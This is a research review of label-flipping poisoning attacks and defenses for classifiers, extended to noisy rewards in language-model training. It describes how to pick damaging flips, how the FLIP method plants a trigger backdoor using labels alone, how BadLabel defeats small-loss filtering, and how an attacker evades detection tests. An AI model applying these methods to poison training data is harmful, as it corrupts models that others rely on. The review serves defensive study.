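An attacker who wants to make a model generally worse can also do more harm by choosing which labels to flip than by flipping at random. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) compares the two under the same limit on the number of flips. In its setting, several participants contribute data to each training step, and a server averages the resulting gradients. The attacker controls the labels of a share k of each batch and can flip a share b of those, so at most a share kb of the batch has a wrong label.

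Random flips partly cancel each other out. The attacker instead picks the flips that turn the average gradient furthest from the direction that correct labels would give. In a single-layer model, each label adds a separate term to the average gradient, so El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi could prove that taking the most harmful flips first is the best choice for a single training step. It may not be the best choice for training as a whole, because a flip that does less harm now could do more later.

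The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with flip budgets from 5% to 45%. Chosen flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random flips, and the damage was measurable even at small budgets.

For the same product kb, access to more labels helped the attacker more than being allowed to flip a larger share of fewer labels. In a batch of 64, an attacker with k = 5% and b = 100% controls three labels and can flip all of them. With k = 50% and b = 10%, the attacker can still flip only three, but chooses them from 32.

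This attacker has much more access than someone who edits a dataset once. They see the model's weights and gradients at every step and choose new flips each time, so an image can have its correct label in one epoch and a wrong one in the next. The models were also very small, with experiments run only on logistic regression and a two-layer network. The results therefore show that the choice of flips matters, but not how much damage a fixed set of flips would do to a deep network.

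To limit the influence of bad participants, some servers take the median of the gradients or drop the most extreme values before averaging. Under both rules, the chosen flips still did considerable harm, approaching that of a known attack in which dishonest participants send invented gradients. A filter for unusually large gradients wouldn't help much, because the attacker's gradients were on average within 3% of the size of honest ones.

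Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, found that flipping the labels of the most influential training examples also substantially lowers the accuracy of RoBERTa, a language model that they fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Their defense simulates an attacker's flips and trains the model to withstand them. It kept accuracy higher as the number of flips grew, but it gives no guarantee for any particular prediction.

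### A limit for every learner

No training method can remove the threat completely, because an attacker can make two possible true rules impossible to tell apart from the training data. Suppose there are two classes and two rules, A and B, either of which could be the true one. The rules disagree in a region D that contains a share 2η of all inputs, and they agree everywhere else. The attacker flips the label of each training example in D independently with probability 1/2.

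1. The attacker doesn't change the inputs, so they have the same distribution whether A or B is true.
2. Outside D, both rules give the same labels, and the attacker leaves them alone.
3. Inside D, each label is now equally likely to name either class. This is so if A is true and also if B is true.
4. The training data therefore have exactly the same distribution under both rules. Any learner, however clever, produces each possible classifier with the same probability in both cases.
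5. At every input in D, the classifier's answer disagrees with either A or B. Its error rate if A is true and its error rate if B is true therefore add up to at least 2η.
6. The average of the two expected error rates is at least η, so at least one of them is η or more.

The attacker flips half the labels in D, which is on average a share η of all labels. With 50,000 training examples and η = 1%, that is about 500 flips. The number typically varies by about 22, so a limit of 600 flips is almost always enough. Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker can flip the same share of it.

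This attack requires no knowledge of the correct labels or the learner. The flips inside D are random, but they do lasting harm because they are concentrated in one region. For two classes, the result matches the limit that Zhu and colleagues proved for inputs whose most common label is wrong, with ε equal to 2η.

If a learner follows the majority label, an attacker who knows the correct labels can raise its error rate to 2η by making wrong labels the majority throughout D.

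The proof assumes that A and B are both plausible. If the learner has other evidence, such as a few trusted labels from D or knowledge from pretraining, it may be able to rule one out.

Random errors spread over all inputs don't have this effect. Suppose every label is wrong with the same probability p, below one half. If D contains m training examples, the chance that at least half of them support the false rule is at most

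exp(−m(1 − 2p)²/2).

With 40% of labels wrong and 500 examples in D, this is less than 1 in 20,000, and it keeps shrinking as m grows. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved a general version in 1988. For a finite list of candidate rules, random errors at any rate below one half don't prevent learning, but they increase the number of examples needed roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2p)².

Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied malicious errors, where an attacker can replace a share of the training examples with any inputs and labels. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate of ε, however many examples it gets, unless the attacker's share is below ε/(1 + ε). If the attacker controls 10% of the examples, no learner can guarantee an error rate below about 11%.

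### Learners that treat each group separately

Jagielski and colleagues proved a related result with a stronger assumption about the learner. Their data have two classes and fall into k separate groups. They call a learner locally dependent if its prediction for a group depends only on the training labels in that group. A locally dependent learner that makes as few training errors as possible must give each group the most common label in that group.

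The smallest group has at most n/k of the n training examples. The attacker adds a copy of that group with every label reversed. The learner then has equally many labels for each answer in that group and can't tell which are genuine, and one more wrong label would give the wrong answer a majority.

When the groups differ in size, the attack can be much smaller than n/k. With 1,000 examples in five groups, n/k is 200, but if the smallest group makes up only 1% of the population, an attack that adds 20 examples succeeds more than 99% of the time. Gupta and colleagues extended the argument to flipped labels and to any group the attacker chooses.

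The assumption of local dependence is the main weakness in applying this theorem to real networks, because a network's predictions for one group also depend on examples from neighboring groups. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that real learners may not fit the assumption, since some groups in their own tests were hard to attack. They also note that the theorem covers only automatic defenses. A carefully labeled validation set could expose an attack if it includes enough examples from the targeted group.

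### Certificates against flips

A developer can still prove that a particular prediction would survive a limited number of flips. A certificate of size r guarantees that changing up to r training labels would not alter the model's answer for a given input, though that answer may be wrong. Certified accuracy at r is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least r. This standard is strict because it lets the attacker choose a different set of flips for each input.

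Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained certificates by adding random label noise of their own. Imagine flipping each training label with probability q, training a classifier, and repeating this for every possible set of flips. The final answer for an input is the one that most of these classifiers give, weighted by how likely each set of flips is. Since the labels are already noisy, a few changes by an attacker make only a small difference to the mix of classifiers. If a share p of them gives the winning answer, then with two classes it can't change as long as

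r(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q) ≤ −½ log(4p(1 − p)).

The left side measures how far r flips can shift the distribution of noisy labels, and the right side measures how large a shift the majority can withstand. More noise hides the attacker's flips better but also makes the classifiers worse and the majority smaller.

With q = 10%, certifying ten flips requires that the losing answer get no more than about 1 vote in 7 × 10¹⁵, which nobody could establish by training a sample of classifiers. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore used linear classifiers on fixed features. The output of such a classifier is a weighted sum of the training labels, which let them calculate a bound on p without sampling. They also derived a tighter formula that certifies about twice as many flips but takes more computation.

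On CIFAR-10, the method certified correct answers against 175 flips for half of the test images. With up to 427 flips, just under 1% of the training labels, certified accuracy stayed above the 10% expected from guessing. The team also attacked an ordinary classifier on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. For more than 99% of the test images, 23 flips or fewer were enough to change the answer. The certified classifier was provably correct against 23 flips on 81.3% of the images. The protection lowered accuracy when there was no attack. In telling a handwritten 1 from a 7, accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network.

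*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) introduces a method that divides the training set into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and has the classifiers vote. Each label belongs to only one part, so one flip can change at most one vote. If the winning class has 701 votes and the runner-up has 100, the winner still leads by at least 401 to 400 after 300 flips. On CIFAR-10, the method certified at least half of the test images against more than 300 flips. With 1,000 classifiers, it can't certify any image against more than 500 flips, because 500 flips could tie even a unanimous vote.

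Both methods give lower bounds, so a prediction may be safer than its certificate indicates. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) gives the first exact certificates for neural networks. It uses the fact that an infinitely wide network trained with a suitable loss gives the same answers as a support vector machine, which classifies each new input by comparing it with the training examples. Finding the worst possible flips then becomes a well-defined search problem, but solving it is practical only with up to a few hundred labeled examples. The same search can show how fragile a model is. When a neural network classified karate club members in a small social network, flipping one label cut its accuracy by 50%.

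Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, made exact certificates practical for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They regularized the support vector machine so strongly that every training example gets the same weight, whatever its label. With two classes labeled +1 and −1, the prediction is then the sign of

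y₁Q₁ + y₂Q₂ + … + yₙQₙ,

where yᵢ is the label of training example i and Qᵢ is its similarity to the new input. This is a vote in which more similar examples count for more.

The exact certificate is easy to compute from this sum. Suppose four examples with similarities 5, 4, 3 and 2 have the label +1, and one with similarity 3 has the label −1. The total is 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 − 3 = 11. Flipping a label changes the total by twice the example's similarity, so flipping the most influential label, the one with similarity 5, lowers the total to 1. Also flipping the one with similarity 4 lowers it to −7. No single flip can therefore change the prediction, but some pairs of flips can.

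On CIFAR-10, a single model of this kind had certified accuracy above the trivial level for up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also combined the exact certificates with voting. With ten classifiers, half of the correctly classified images had certificates of at least 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 classifiers of the same type, so a large number of classifiers is not always necessary. Both figures are below the 300 flips that *Deep Partition Aggregation* reports for half of all test images, so the new method improves the analysis of these classifiers more than it raises the best median.

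These certificates apply to simple classifiers. The CIFAR-10 model takes features that another network learned without labels and passes them through one infinitely wide linear layer. For networks of ordinary width, the guarantee is only approximate, but the approximation improves as the width grows.

The certificates are also no larger than some plausible attacks. Under the majority rule, overturning one of 100 equal clusters in CIFAR-10 takes about 250 flips. The first two methods certify half of the test images against 175 and 300 flips respectively. The other half have smaller certificates or are misclassified, and an attacker can look for a target among them.

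Certificates against flips don't cover an attacker who adds examples, as Jagielski's attacker did. For such attacks, *Deep Partition Aggregation* certifies half of the CIFAR-10 test images against only nine insertions or deletions. The number is probably this low partly because the method can no longer safely use features learned from the unlabeled images, since the attacker may have supplied some of those images.

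## Does the order of learning expose deliberately chosen flips?

The order of learning exposes random label errors well, but an attacker can choose flips that a network fits as early as the right labels, or earlier. Many methods for noisy labels assume that a network fits the right labels first, so an example that still has a high loss after a few epochs probably has a wrong label. This holds only if the wrong labels don't form a pattern of their own.

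### Small-loss selection

Small-loss selection treats the examples with the lowest losses as correctly labeled and trains only on those. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks together. In every batch, each network picks its lowest-loss examples and passes them to the other network, which updates its weights only on those. The two networks make different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the errors that the other let through.

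In epoch T, each network keeps this share of the batch:

1 − τ × min(T/10, 1),

where τ is the share of wrong labels, which the developer has to know or estimate. If half the labels are wrong, the networks keep 95% of each batch in the first epoch, 75% in the fifth and 50% from the tenth onward. They start by learning from nearly everything and drop the high-loss examples before memorizing them. On MNIST with half the labels wrong at random, ordinary training ended at 66% test accuracy and co-teaching at 91%.

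*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) notes that most selection methods still rely on early learning. Selection must start after the network has learned the right labels but before it begins to fit the wrong ones. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) supports this approach with a two-stage theory of early learning.

AUROC, the measure from the chest X-ray comparison, can also show how well a suspicion score separates wrong labels from right ones. Here it is the chance that a random wrong label scores higher than a random right one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose the score is the loss, and three wrong labels have losses of 5, 3 and 1 while two right labels have losses of 2 and 0.5. The wrong label has the higher loss in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

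Signals from early training do very well on this measure when the errors are random. Moturu and colleagues tested several on CIFAR-100 with 50% random noise. One of them, AUM, tracks how far the network's score for the given label exceeds its highest score for any other class. It had an AUROC of 0.968 by the third epoch.

### When wrong labels form a pattern

Han and colleagues acknowledge that a low loss indicates a correct label only if the classifier is already reliable, and they rely on early learning to make it reliable. They also write, in criticizing a rival method, that noisy labels "are evenly spread across the whole space of examples". That is true of the noise in their experiments, but an attacker could spread the flips unevenly.

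*Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019) says more directly that the wrong labels must not "form their own more dominant pattern". It equates this with having fewer than half the labels wrong. The two are equivalent if the errors are evenly spread, but not if they are concentrated.

The earlier example of 100 almost identical images shows where the inference reverses. Suppose the right label is +1, and a share w of the images have the label −1. Early in training, the network's output on all of them settles at the average label, 1 − 2w. The squared losses are then

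- 4w² on each right label, and
- 4(1 − w)² on each wrong label.

With 10% of the labels wrong, the average loss is 0.04 on the right labels and 3.24 on the wrong ones, so the wrong labels stand out. With 60% wrong, the loss is 1.44 on the right labels and 0.64 on the wrong ones, so the right labels look suspicious. Small-loss selection would then tend to discard the 40 right labels and keep the 60 wrong ones, leaving the group with a larger share of wrong labels than before. In a dataset of 50,000 examples, those 60 flips are only 0.12% of the labels.

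Such noise can also arise without an attacker. In *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) studied wrong labels that dominate a subclass, a narrower group within a class. Networks quickly memorized these labels early in training, so early stopping was a poor way to select trustworthy examples. The team instead looked at features from networks trained for a long time, which captured the content of the images better.

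### Flips that a network learns first

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *BadLabel*, designed flips that defeat small-loss selection. They first train a network on the correct labels for 120 epochs and keep an affinity score for every pairing of an image with a class. After each epoch, the score falls by

0.1 × (−log q),

where q is the probability that the network gives to that class. If the network gives a truck a probability of 0.01 for "car" and 0.0001 for "frog", the scores fall by 0.46 and 0.92. The algorithm also rescales the scores after every epoch. At the end, it picks the images with the lowest score for any class and changes each one's label to that class.

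The algorithm therefore chooses the labels that a well-trained network would rate least likely. Anyone who had such a network could easily spot them, but the victim trains on the flipped labels. The flipped images tend to lie far from the class boundaries, and they cluster together. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped, the wrong labels had lower losses than the right ones after five epochs. As training continued, the two sets of losses became nearly indistinguishable.

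The table compares BadLabel with random errors and with errors near the class boundaries, each affecting 40% of CIFAR-10's labels. DivideMix sorts the examples into low-loss and high-loss groups, then keeps the high-loss images but ignores their labels. ProMix is another selection method. The figures are the best test accuracies reached during training.

| Method | Random errors | Errors near boundaries | BadLabel |
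|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.9% | 78.9% | 58.8% |
| Co-teaching | 84.8% | 73.4% | 56.8% |
| DivideMix | 95.1% | 85.8% | 58.4% |
| ProMix | 97.0% | 91.3% | 48.4% |
| Robust DivideMix, the team's countermeasure | 94.8% | 89.7% | 86.7% |

None of the 11 existing methods exceeded 66.3% accuracy under BadLabel at this level. At 60% flips, the selection methods DivideMix and co-teaching reached only 28.4% and 14.4%, compared with 39.6% for ordinary training, as one would expect if selection discards correct labels and keeps wrong ones.

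Under ordinary training, accuracy was close to the share of labels that were still correct. It was 76.8% with 20% of the labels flipped, 58.8% with 40%, 39.6% with 60% and 17.8% with 80%. Drory's team had found the same relationship when they relabeled whole clusters of similar images, which suggests that BadLabel lowers accuracy in much the same way.

The smallest BadLabel attack in these comparisons flips 20% of the labels, far more than most attackers could change, and ProMix still reached 95.0% accuracy against it. The results show that a network can learn deliberately chosen flips first. They don't show that a few such flips would ruin a model's overall accuracy.

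### The countermeasure

Robust DivideMix starts with a few epochs of ordinary training, then shifts every label slightly in the direction that raises its loss. Zhang, Song and colleagues found that the wrong labels had lower losses than the right labels before the shift and higher losses after it, so the method can select a small set of mostly correct labels. In later epochs it goes back to the ordinary losses, but updates its selection only when a statistical test finds two clearly separate groups.

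This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.4% to 86.7% with 40% of the labels flipped, and from 28.4% to 76.5% with 60% flipped. With 80% flipped, accuracy reached only 27.4%. At that level, most labels are wrong and concentrated in clusters, so for many images the labels probably favor the wrong class.

The countermeasure worked less well on CIFAR-100. With 40% flips, its accuracy was 46.6%, compared with 42.7% for ordinary DivideMix and 58.6% for RoG, another existing method. It also did worse than ordinary DivideMix on some conventional noise, reaching 61.6% instead of 82.0% on CIFAR-10 with 80% random errors. BadLabel chooses its flips without regard to this defense, so the results don't show how well the defense would work against an attacker who knew about it.

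### A backdoor made only of labels

Wrong labels can also carry a hidden pattern while remaining a minority in every class. In an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to some training images and gives them the wrong label. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that an attacker can plant a backdoor for a chosen trigger by changing only the training labels. In the main experiment, their method, FLIP, makes a network classify trucks as deer when a faint wave pattern covers the picture.

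The attacker first trains a network with an ordinary backdoor, using images that do contain the trigger, and saves its weights θ at many points. From each saved point, the attacker compares two training steps. One uses the images with triggers and leads to weights θ′. The other uses the original images with adjustable labels and leads to weights φ′. The attacker then tunes the labels to reduce

‖θ′ − φ′‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖².

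If this were zero at every step, the original images with the tuned labels would produce the same backdoored network. The tuned labels are scores for all the classes, so the attacker rounds them to single classes. The attacker relabels the images where the highest-scoring wrong class beats the true class by the most, giving each that wrong class, and leaves the other labels unchanged.

On CIFAR-10, 1,500 flips (3% of the labels) made a network classify 99.8% of trucks with the trigger as deer, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 92.4% to 89.9%. When the team relabeled 1,500 randomly chosen trucks as deer, the trigger worked only 23.0% of the time. Reaching 94.9% required relabeling all 5,000 trucks. When the team relabeled the 1,500 trucks that most resembled the trigger, it worked 32.0% of the time, only slightly better than with random selection, so simple resemblance doesn't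 explain the attack.

The attacker can compute effective labels from only the early part of the backdoored network's training. Labels computed from its first epoch gave a success rate of 86.8%, and labels from its first five epochs gave 99.6%. Labels computed from an untrained network gave 22.4%, no better than random flips. FLIP therefore exploits early training updates, and small-loss selection relies on wrong labels having little influence during that period. These results don't establish when the victim's network learns the backdoor, because the victim trains for 200 epochs.

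FLIP works less well under some other conditions. Its success rate was 29.9% with a trigger that changes only three pixels, and 21.8% with the wave pattern when the attacker had only a fifth of the victim's training images. A mismatch between the attacker's network and the victim's mattered less. Flips designed with a 32-layer ResNet still worked 98.0% of the time on an 18-layer one.

### Does the trained network reveal the flips?

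In an October 2026 audit, *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Arnab Dey and Mohammad Mahfuzul Islam repeated the attack and tested whether a defender could find the flips. With the wave pattern, the network classified triggered trucks as "deer" 99.7% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by about three points. With a small patch as the trigger, the success rate was only 32.4%, compared with the 99.9% Jha and colleagues had reported. But Dey and Islam put the patch in one corner, whereas the original attack put it in all four, so the lower rate isn't a true failure to reproduce the result.

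Of the 1,500 flips, 1,297 were on truck images, about a quarter of that class. In a second attack, which made the network classify dog images with the trigger as cats, 1,416 were on dog images. In both attacks, the flips were concentrated in one class but changed only a minority of its labels.

The simplest check is the loss on each training label after training. Its AUROC was 0.893 for the truck attack and 0.757 for the dog attack, so wrong labels tended to have higher losses. But to catch 90% of the flips, a defender would also have to delete 14,382 correctly labeled images in the truck attack and 29,393 (about three-fifths of all the correct labels) in the dog attack. Dey and Islam measured these losses on a fully trained network, so their results don't show how well the check would have worked after a few epochs.

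A second check uses the network's features. For each training image, it finds the 20 images with the most similar features and computes

disagreement = share of the 20 neighbors whose label differs from the image's own.

Dey and Islam applied this test to the same images and labels with three sets of features. The first came from the victim's network, a ResNet trained on the flipped labels. The second came from the same kind of network trained on correct labels, which a real defender wouldn't have. The third came from DINOv2, the vision model that learned from unlabeled images, with its weights frozen. The table also gives AUPRC, roughly the share of flagged labels that are wrong, averaged as the test flags more labels. Random guessing would give about 0.03.

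| Source of the features | AUROC, dog attack | AUPRC, dog attack | AUPRC, truck attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the flipped labels | 0.546 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Same network trained on correct labels | 0.995 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 0.967 | 0.35 | 0.61 |

On the victim's own features, the test did little better than guessing in the dog attack, because the victim's network had changed its features to fit the flipped labels. Training on labels does not in itself produce poor features, since the network trained on correct labels did best of all. Jha and colleagues also observed that the features of the flipped images began to merge with those of the attacker's class during training. A dog labeled "cat" then has cats as its neighbors, so its label matches theirs.

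DINOv2 was trained without these labels, so it still places the dog among other dogs. If the flips were spread evenly among the dogs, about 28% of its neighbors would be labeled "cat" and 72% "dog". A dog labeled "cat" would then have a disagreement of about 0.72, and one labeled "dog" about 0.28.

In the dog attack, 200 epochs of training on the flipped labels hid the flips from the neighbor test, so the long-trained features that helped Bai and colleagues aren't reliable in general.

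The victim's features do contain some trace of the attack, which methods that ignore the labels can use. SPECTRE, a defense that searches these features for statistically unusual images within each class, reduced the truck attack's success rate to 1.7% in tests by Jha and colleagues. In Dey and Islam's version, SPECTRE deleted 10,000 images to reduce that rate to 1.0%, but deleting the same number still left the dog attack with a 51.3% success rate.

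### What frozen features restore

The attacker's labels can't alter frozen features, so the defender can use those features as evidence. Dey and Islam tested whether this made the final model safer by deleting suspicious images and retraining the network. They identified the images by comparing each one's DINOv2 features with the average features of every class. In the truck attack, deleting 2,981 images reduced the success rate from 99.7% to 0.2% and brought clean accuracy back to 92.2%. In the dog attack, deleting 2,728 images reduced the success rate from 94.7% to 24.3%, though even a network trained on correct labels mistakes 6.1% of the triggered dogs for cats.

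A test with a higher AUROC can still leave a less safe model. In the dog attack, the neighbor test had an AUROC of 0.967 and the class-average test had 0.951. But after the same number of deletions, the attack still worked 53.6% of the time with the neighbor test, compared with 25.7% with the class-average test. There are 48,500 correct labels, so even with an AUROC of 0.967, an average flip ranks below about 1,600 of them. A defender who deletes only the top of the list can therefore miss many flips.

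DINOv2's features also carry knowledge from outside the dataset. Without any training on CIFAR-10, they let a nearest-neighbor classifier reach 96.3% accuracy. Such outside evidence can distinguish two rules when the training labels can't. It may not be available for medical scans or satellite pictures, which look unlike the images DINOv2 was trained on, and Dey and Islam didn't test such data.

Even with good features, the neighbor test fails where wrong labels are the local majority, as in the earlier group with 13 wrong labels and 12 right ones. The class-average test may do better there, because so few flips barely change the average of a class with 5,000 images. FLIP doesn't test this, since it leaves most dogs correctly labeled.

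### An attacker who knows the test

An attacker who knows which features and test the defender uses can avoid flips that would look suspicious. Dey and Islam simulated this by giving the attacker the defender's scoring code. In the dog attack, the class-average test found only 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade it, while the neighbor test found 58.5% of the same flips.

The neighbor test is harder to evade. At one setting, the attacker could find only 5 flips that passed it, compared with 579 that passed the class-average test. A flip passes the neighbor test only if enough similar images already have the new label, so the attacker has the best chance when the two classes look alike. Dey and Islam counted the images that could take the new label and still agree with at least half of their neighbors. They found 265 when relabeling dogs as cats and none when relabeling trucks as deer. These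 counts assume that all the other labels are correct. If the attacker flips images that are close together, they can count as agreeing neighbors for each other, which allows more flips to pass.

Choosing flips that evade the test makes the attack less effective. The dog attack's success rate fell from 94.7% to between 14% and 24% when the attacker had to keep the flips inconspicuous and the defender deleted 5% of the data and retrained. The deletions accounted for only four or five points of that drop, so most of it came from the limits on which labels the attacker could flip. Switching to a test that the attacker hadn't prepared for brought no clear benefit.

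A more capable attacker might do better. The simulated one chose which images to relabel, but it didn't choose new target labels or redesign the backdoor around the test.

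## Do large language models tolerate wrong labels in the same way?

Large language models can learn from a training signal with many random errors, much as image classifiers can, as long as right answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones. Some models got better at mathematics when their rewards were entirely random, but that gain didn't come from the rewards. Extra clean data gives little protection against planted text that teaches a model to respond to a trigger.

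A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, each token of ordinary text therefore acts as the label for the tokens before it. Later stages use other kinds of label:

- In fine-tuning, the label is a written answer that the model learns to give to a request.
- In preference training, a person compares two replies to the same request, and the label records which one the person chose.
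- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solutions to a problem. A checker, usually a program, gives each solution a reward of 1 or 0.

### How much can a language model memorize?

The random-label experiments used real images and randomized only the labels. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) made the whole dataset random. They trained small language models on strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn uniformly from 2,048 possibilities. Earlier tokens don't help predict later ones, so a model can lower its loss on the training strings only by memorizing them.

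Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, so each string carries 704. For N strings,

memorized bits = 704N − the bits needed to encode the strings with the model's help.

Encoding a token takes −log₂ q bits if the model gives it probability q. If the model gives the right token a probability of 1/2, encoding it takes 1 bit instead of 11, so the model has stored 10 bits about it.

Models with enough capacity memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total amount memorized leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most 25.1 million bits, enough for about 35,700 strings. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

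Random image labels need much less room. At 3.6 bits per weight, small Inception could hold 5.9 million bits, about 36 times the 166,000 in CIFAR-10's random labels. This comparison is rough because capacity depends on the network and the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that transformers stored about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar test with random labels. Even at that rate, small Inception could hold about eight times the bits in CIFAR-10's random labels.

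Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text. Memorization of particular passages first increased with the size of the dataset, then decreased as the models relied more on patterns that many passages share. Current models train on far more text than they could store. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes, and Morris and colleagues give the example of a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes. Such a model could still memorize a few wrong labels. A reversed preference is only one bit, so the model has room for as many flips as an attacker could plausibly make.

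### Do random rewards teach a model anything?

Many experiments with rewards use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several solutions to one problem, and the algorithm computes for each

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of four solutions gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, its advantage is about 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.58.

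In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with rewards decided by a coin toss instead of the checker. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems, rose from 49.4% by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Rewarding only answers that matched a chosen wrong answer raised accuracy by 24.1 points.

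The model could not memorize these rewards as it could fixed random labels, because every new solution received a new random reward. The rewards also contained no information about which solutions were right, so the improvement must have come from something else.

Part of the gain came from the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues then made the original model begin each answer with a sentence announcing the use of Python. This alone raised accuracy to 64.4%, an increase about 70% as large as the one from random rewards. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, from 36.8%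 to 15.2%. Random rewards also did little for Llama and OLMo models, and made some of them worse.

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping, a detail of GRPO, made random rewards favor what the model already tended to do. Clipping limits how far a round of updates can change a token's probability, for example by 20% in either direction. Above the upper limit, the algorithm ignores further increases but still applies decreases. Below the lower limit, it does the opposite.

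*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with two tokens. A token with a probability of 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, so clipping can apply in either direction. For a token at 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit applies and clipping pushes the token's probability up on average. When Shao's team turned clipping off, the steady gain disappeared, though individual runs still got better or worse by chance.

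Wu and colleagues argue that the model was mainly recalling test problems from pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them word for word, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Neither model completed any problems from a benchmark released later. They then generated new arithmetic problems that neither model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on these problems, random rewards brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

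In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly generated problems too, so memorized test problems can't be the whole explanation. They compared two versions of OLMo-2, one saved at the end of general pretraining and the other slightly later, after the developers had begun training it on more carefully selected data. They trained both on the same solutions, written by the earlier version, with the same random rewards. Over 16 runs, accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 points for the earlier version and 4.5 for the later one. In the later version's best run, accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80.0%.

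That best run is a poor measure of what random rewards usually do. Picking it out also requires the correct answers to the test problems, so the selection uses information that the rewards lacked. The difference in average gains is better evidence that the effect depends on the starting model.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training problems with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The model can hardly have learned mathematics from meaningless problems with meaningless rewards, so training must have strengthened an ability it already had.

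Researchers still dispute the mechanism. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects the clipping explanation and credits the strength of the starting model, because a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong solutions that could be rewarded at random. But none of these explanations involves the model learning from the random rewards. In a revised abstract, Shao and colleagues write that such rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Their result therefore differs from the dilution experiments with image classifiers, where the correct label stayed slightly more common than any wrong one and the network learned from that difference.

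### Rewards that are only partly wrong

A checker that makes random mistakes can still teach a model something. Suppose it rewards a wrong solution with probability f and rejects a right one with probability m. The average reward is then 1 − m for right solutions and f for wrong ones, so right solutions lead by

J = 1 − f − m.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so learning depends on this lead. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that random errors slow learning as long as J is positive, stop it at J = 0 and reverse it below that. Experiments on programming tasks reproduced the boundary at zero. If both kinds of error have the same rate p, J = 1 − 2p, which reaches zero at p = 50%, the same threshold as for random label errors with two classes.

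*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards, and the table shows results from three of them. The programming results come from *Rate or Fate?* and the arithmetic results from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026).

| Task | Errors in the rewards | Score with correct rewards | Score with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | Reversed on a random 40% of questions | 75.85 | 72.02 |
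| Programming, J = 0.3 | Random, mostly rejecting right solutions | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| Programming, J = 0.3 | Random, mostly accepting wrong solutions | 20.8 | 14.6 |
| Arithmetic | Accepts any answer that opens with "Certainly" | 85.6 | 64.3 |
| Arithmetic | Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 85.6 | 0.6 |

The model in the first row tolerated random errors well. It started at 4.82%, so it made nearly all of its usual progress even though J was only 0.2. But part of that progress may not have depended on the rewards, since Qwen models can improve even with random rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

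Some reports of tolerance also overstated how many labels were wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked training data that was supposedly 100% wrong and found correct answers in it. After they removed these, a model trained on the remaining data did 8–10% worse on mathematics than one trained on clean data. Accuracy was 5–12% lower with real human mistakes in a task that turns questions into database queries. According to Gupta and Joshi, the wrong mathematics answers were ones the model tended to give, so they were not random errors.

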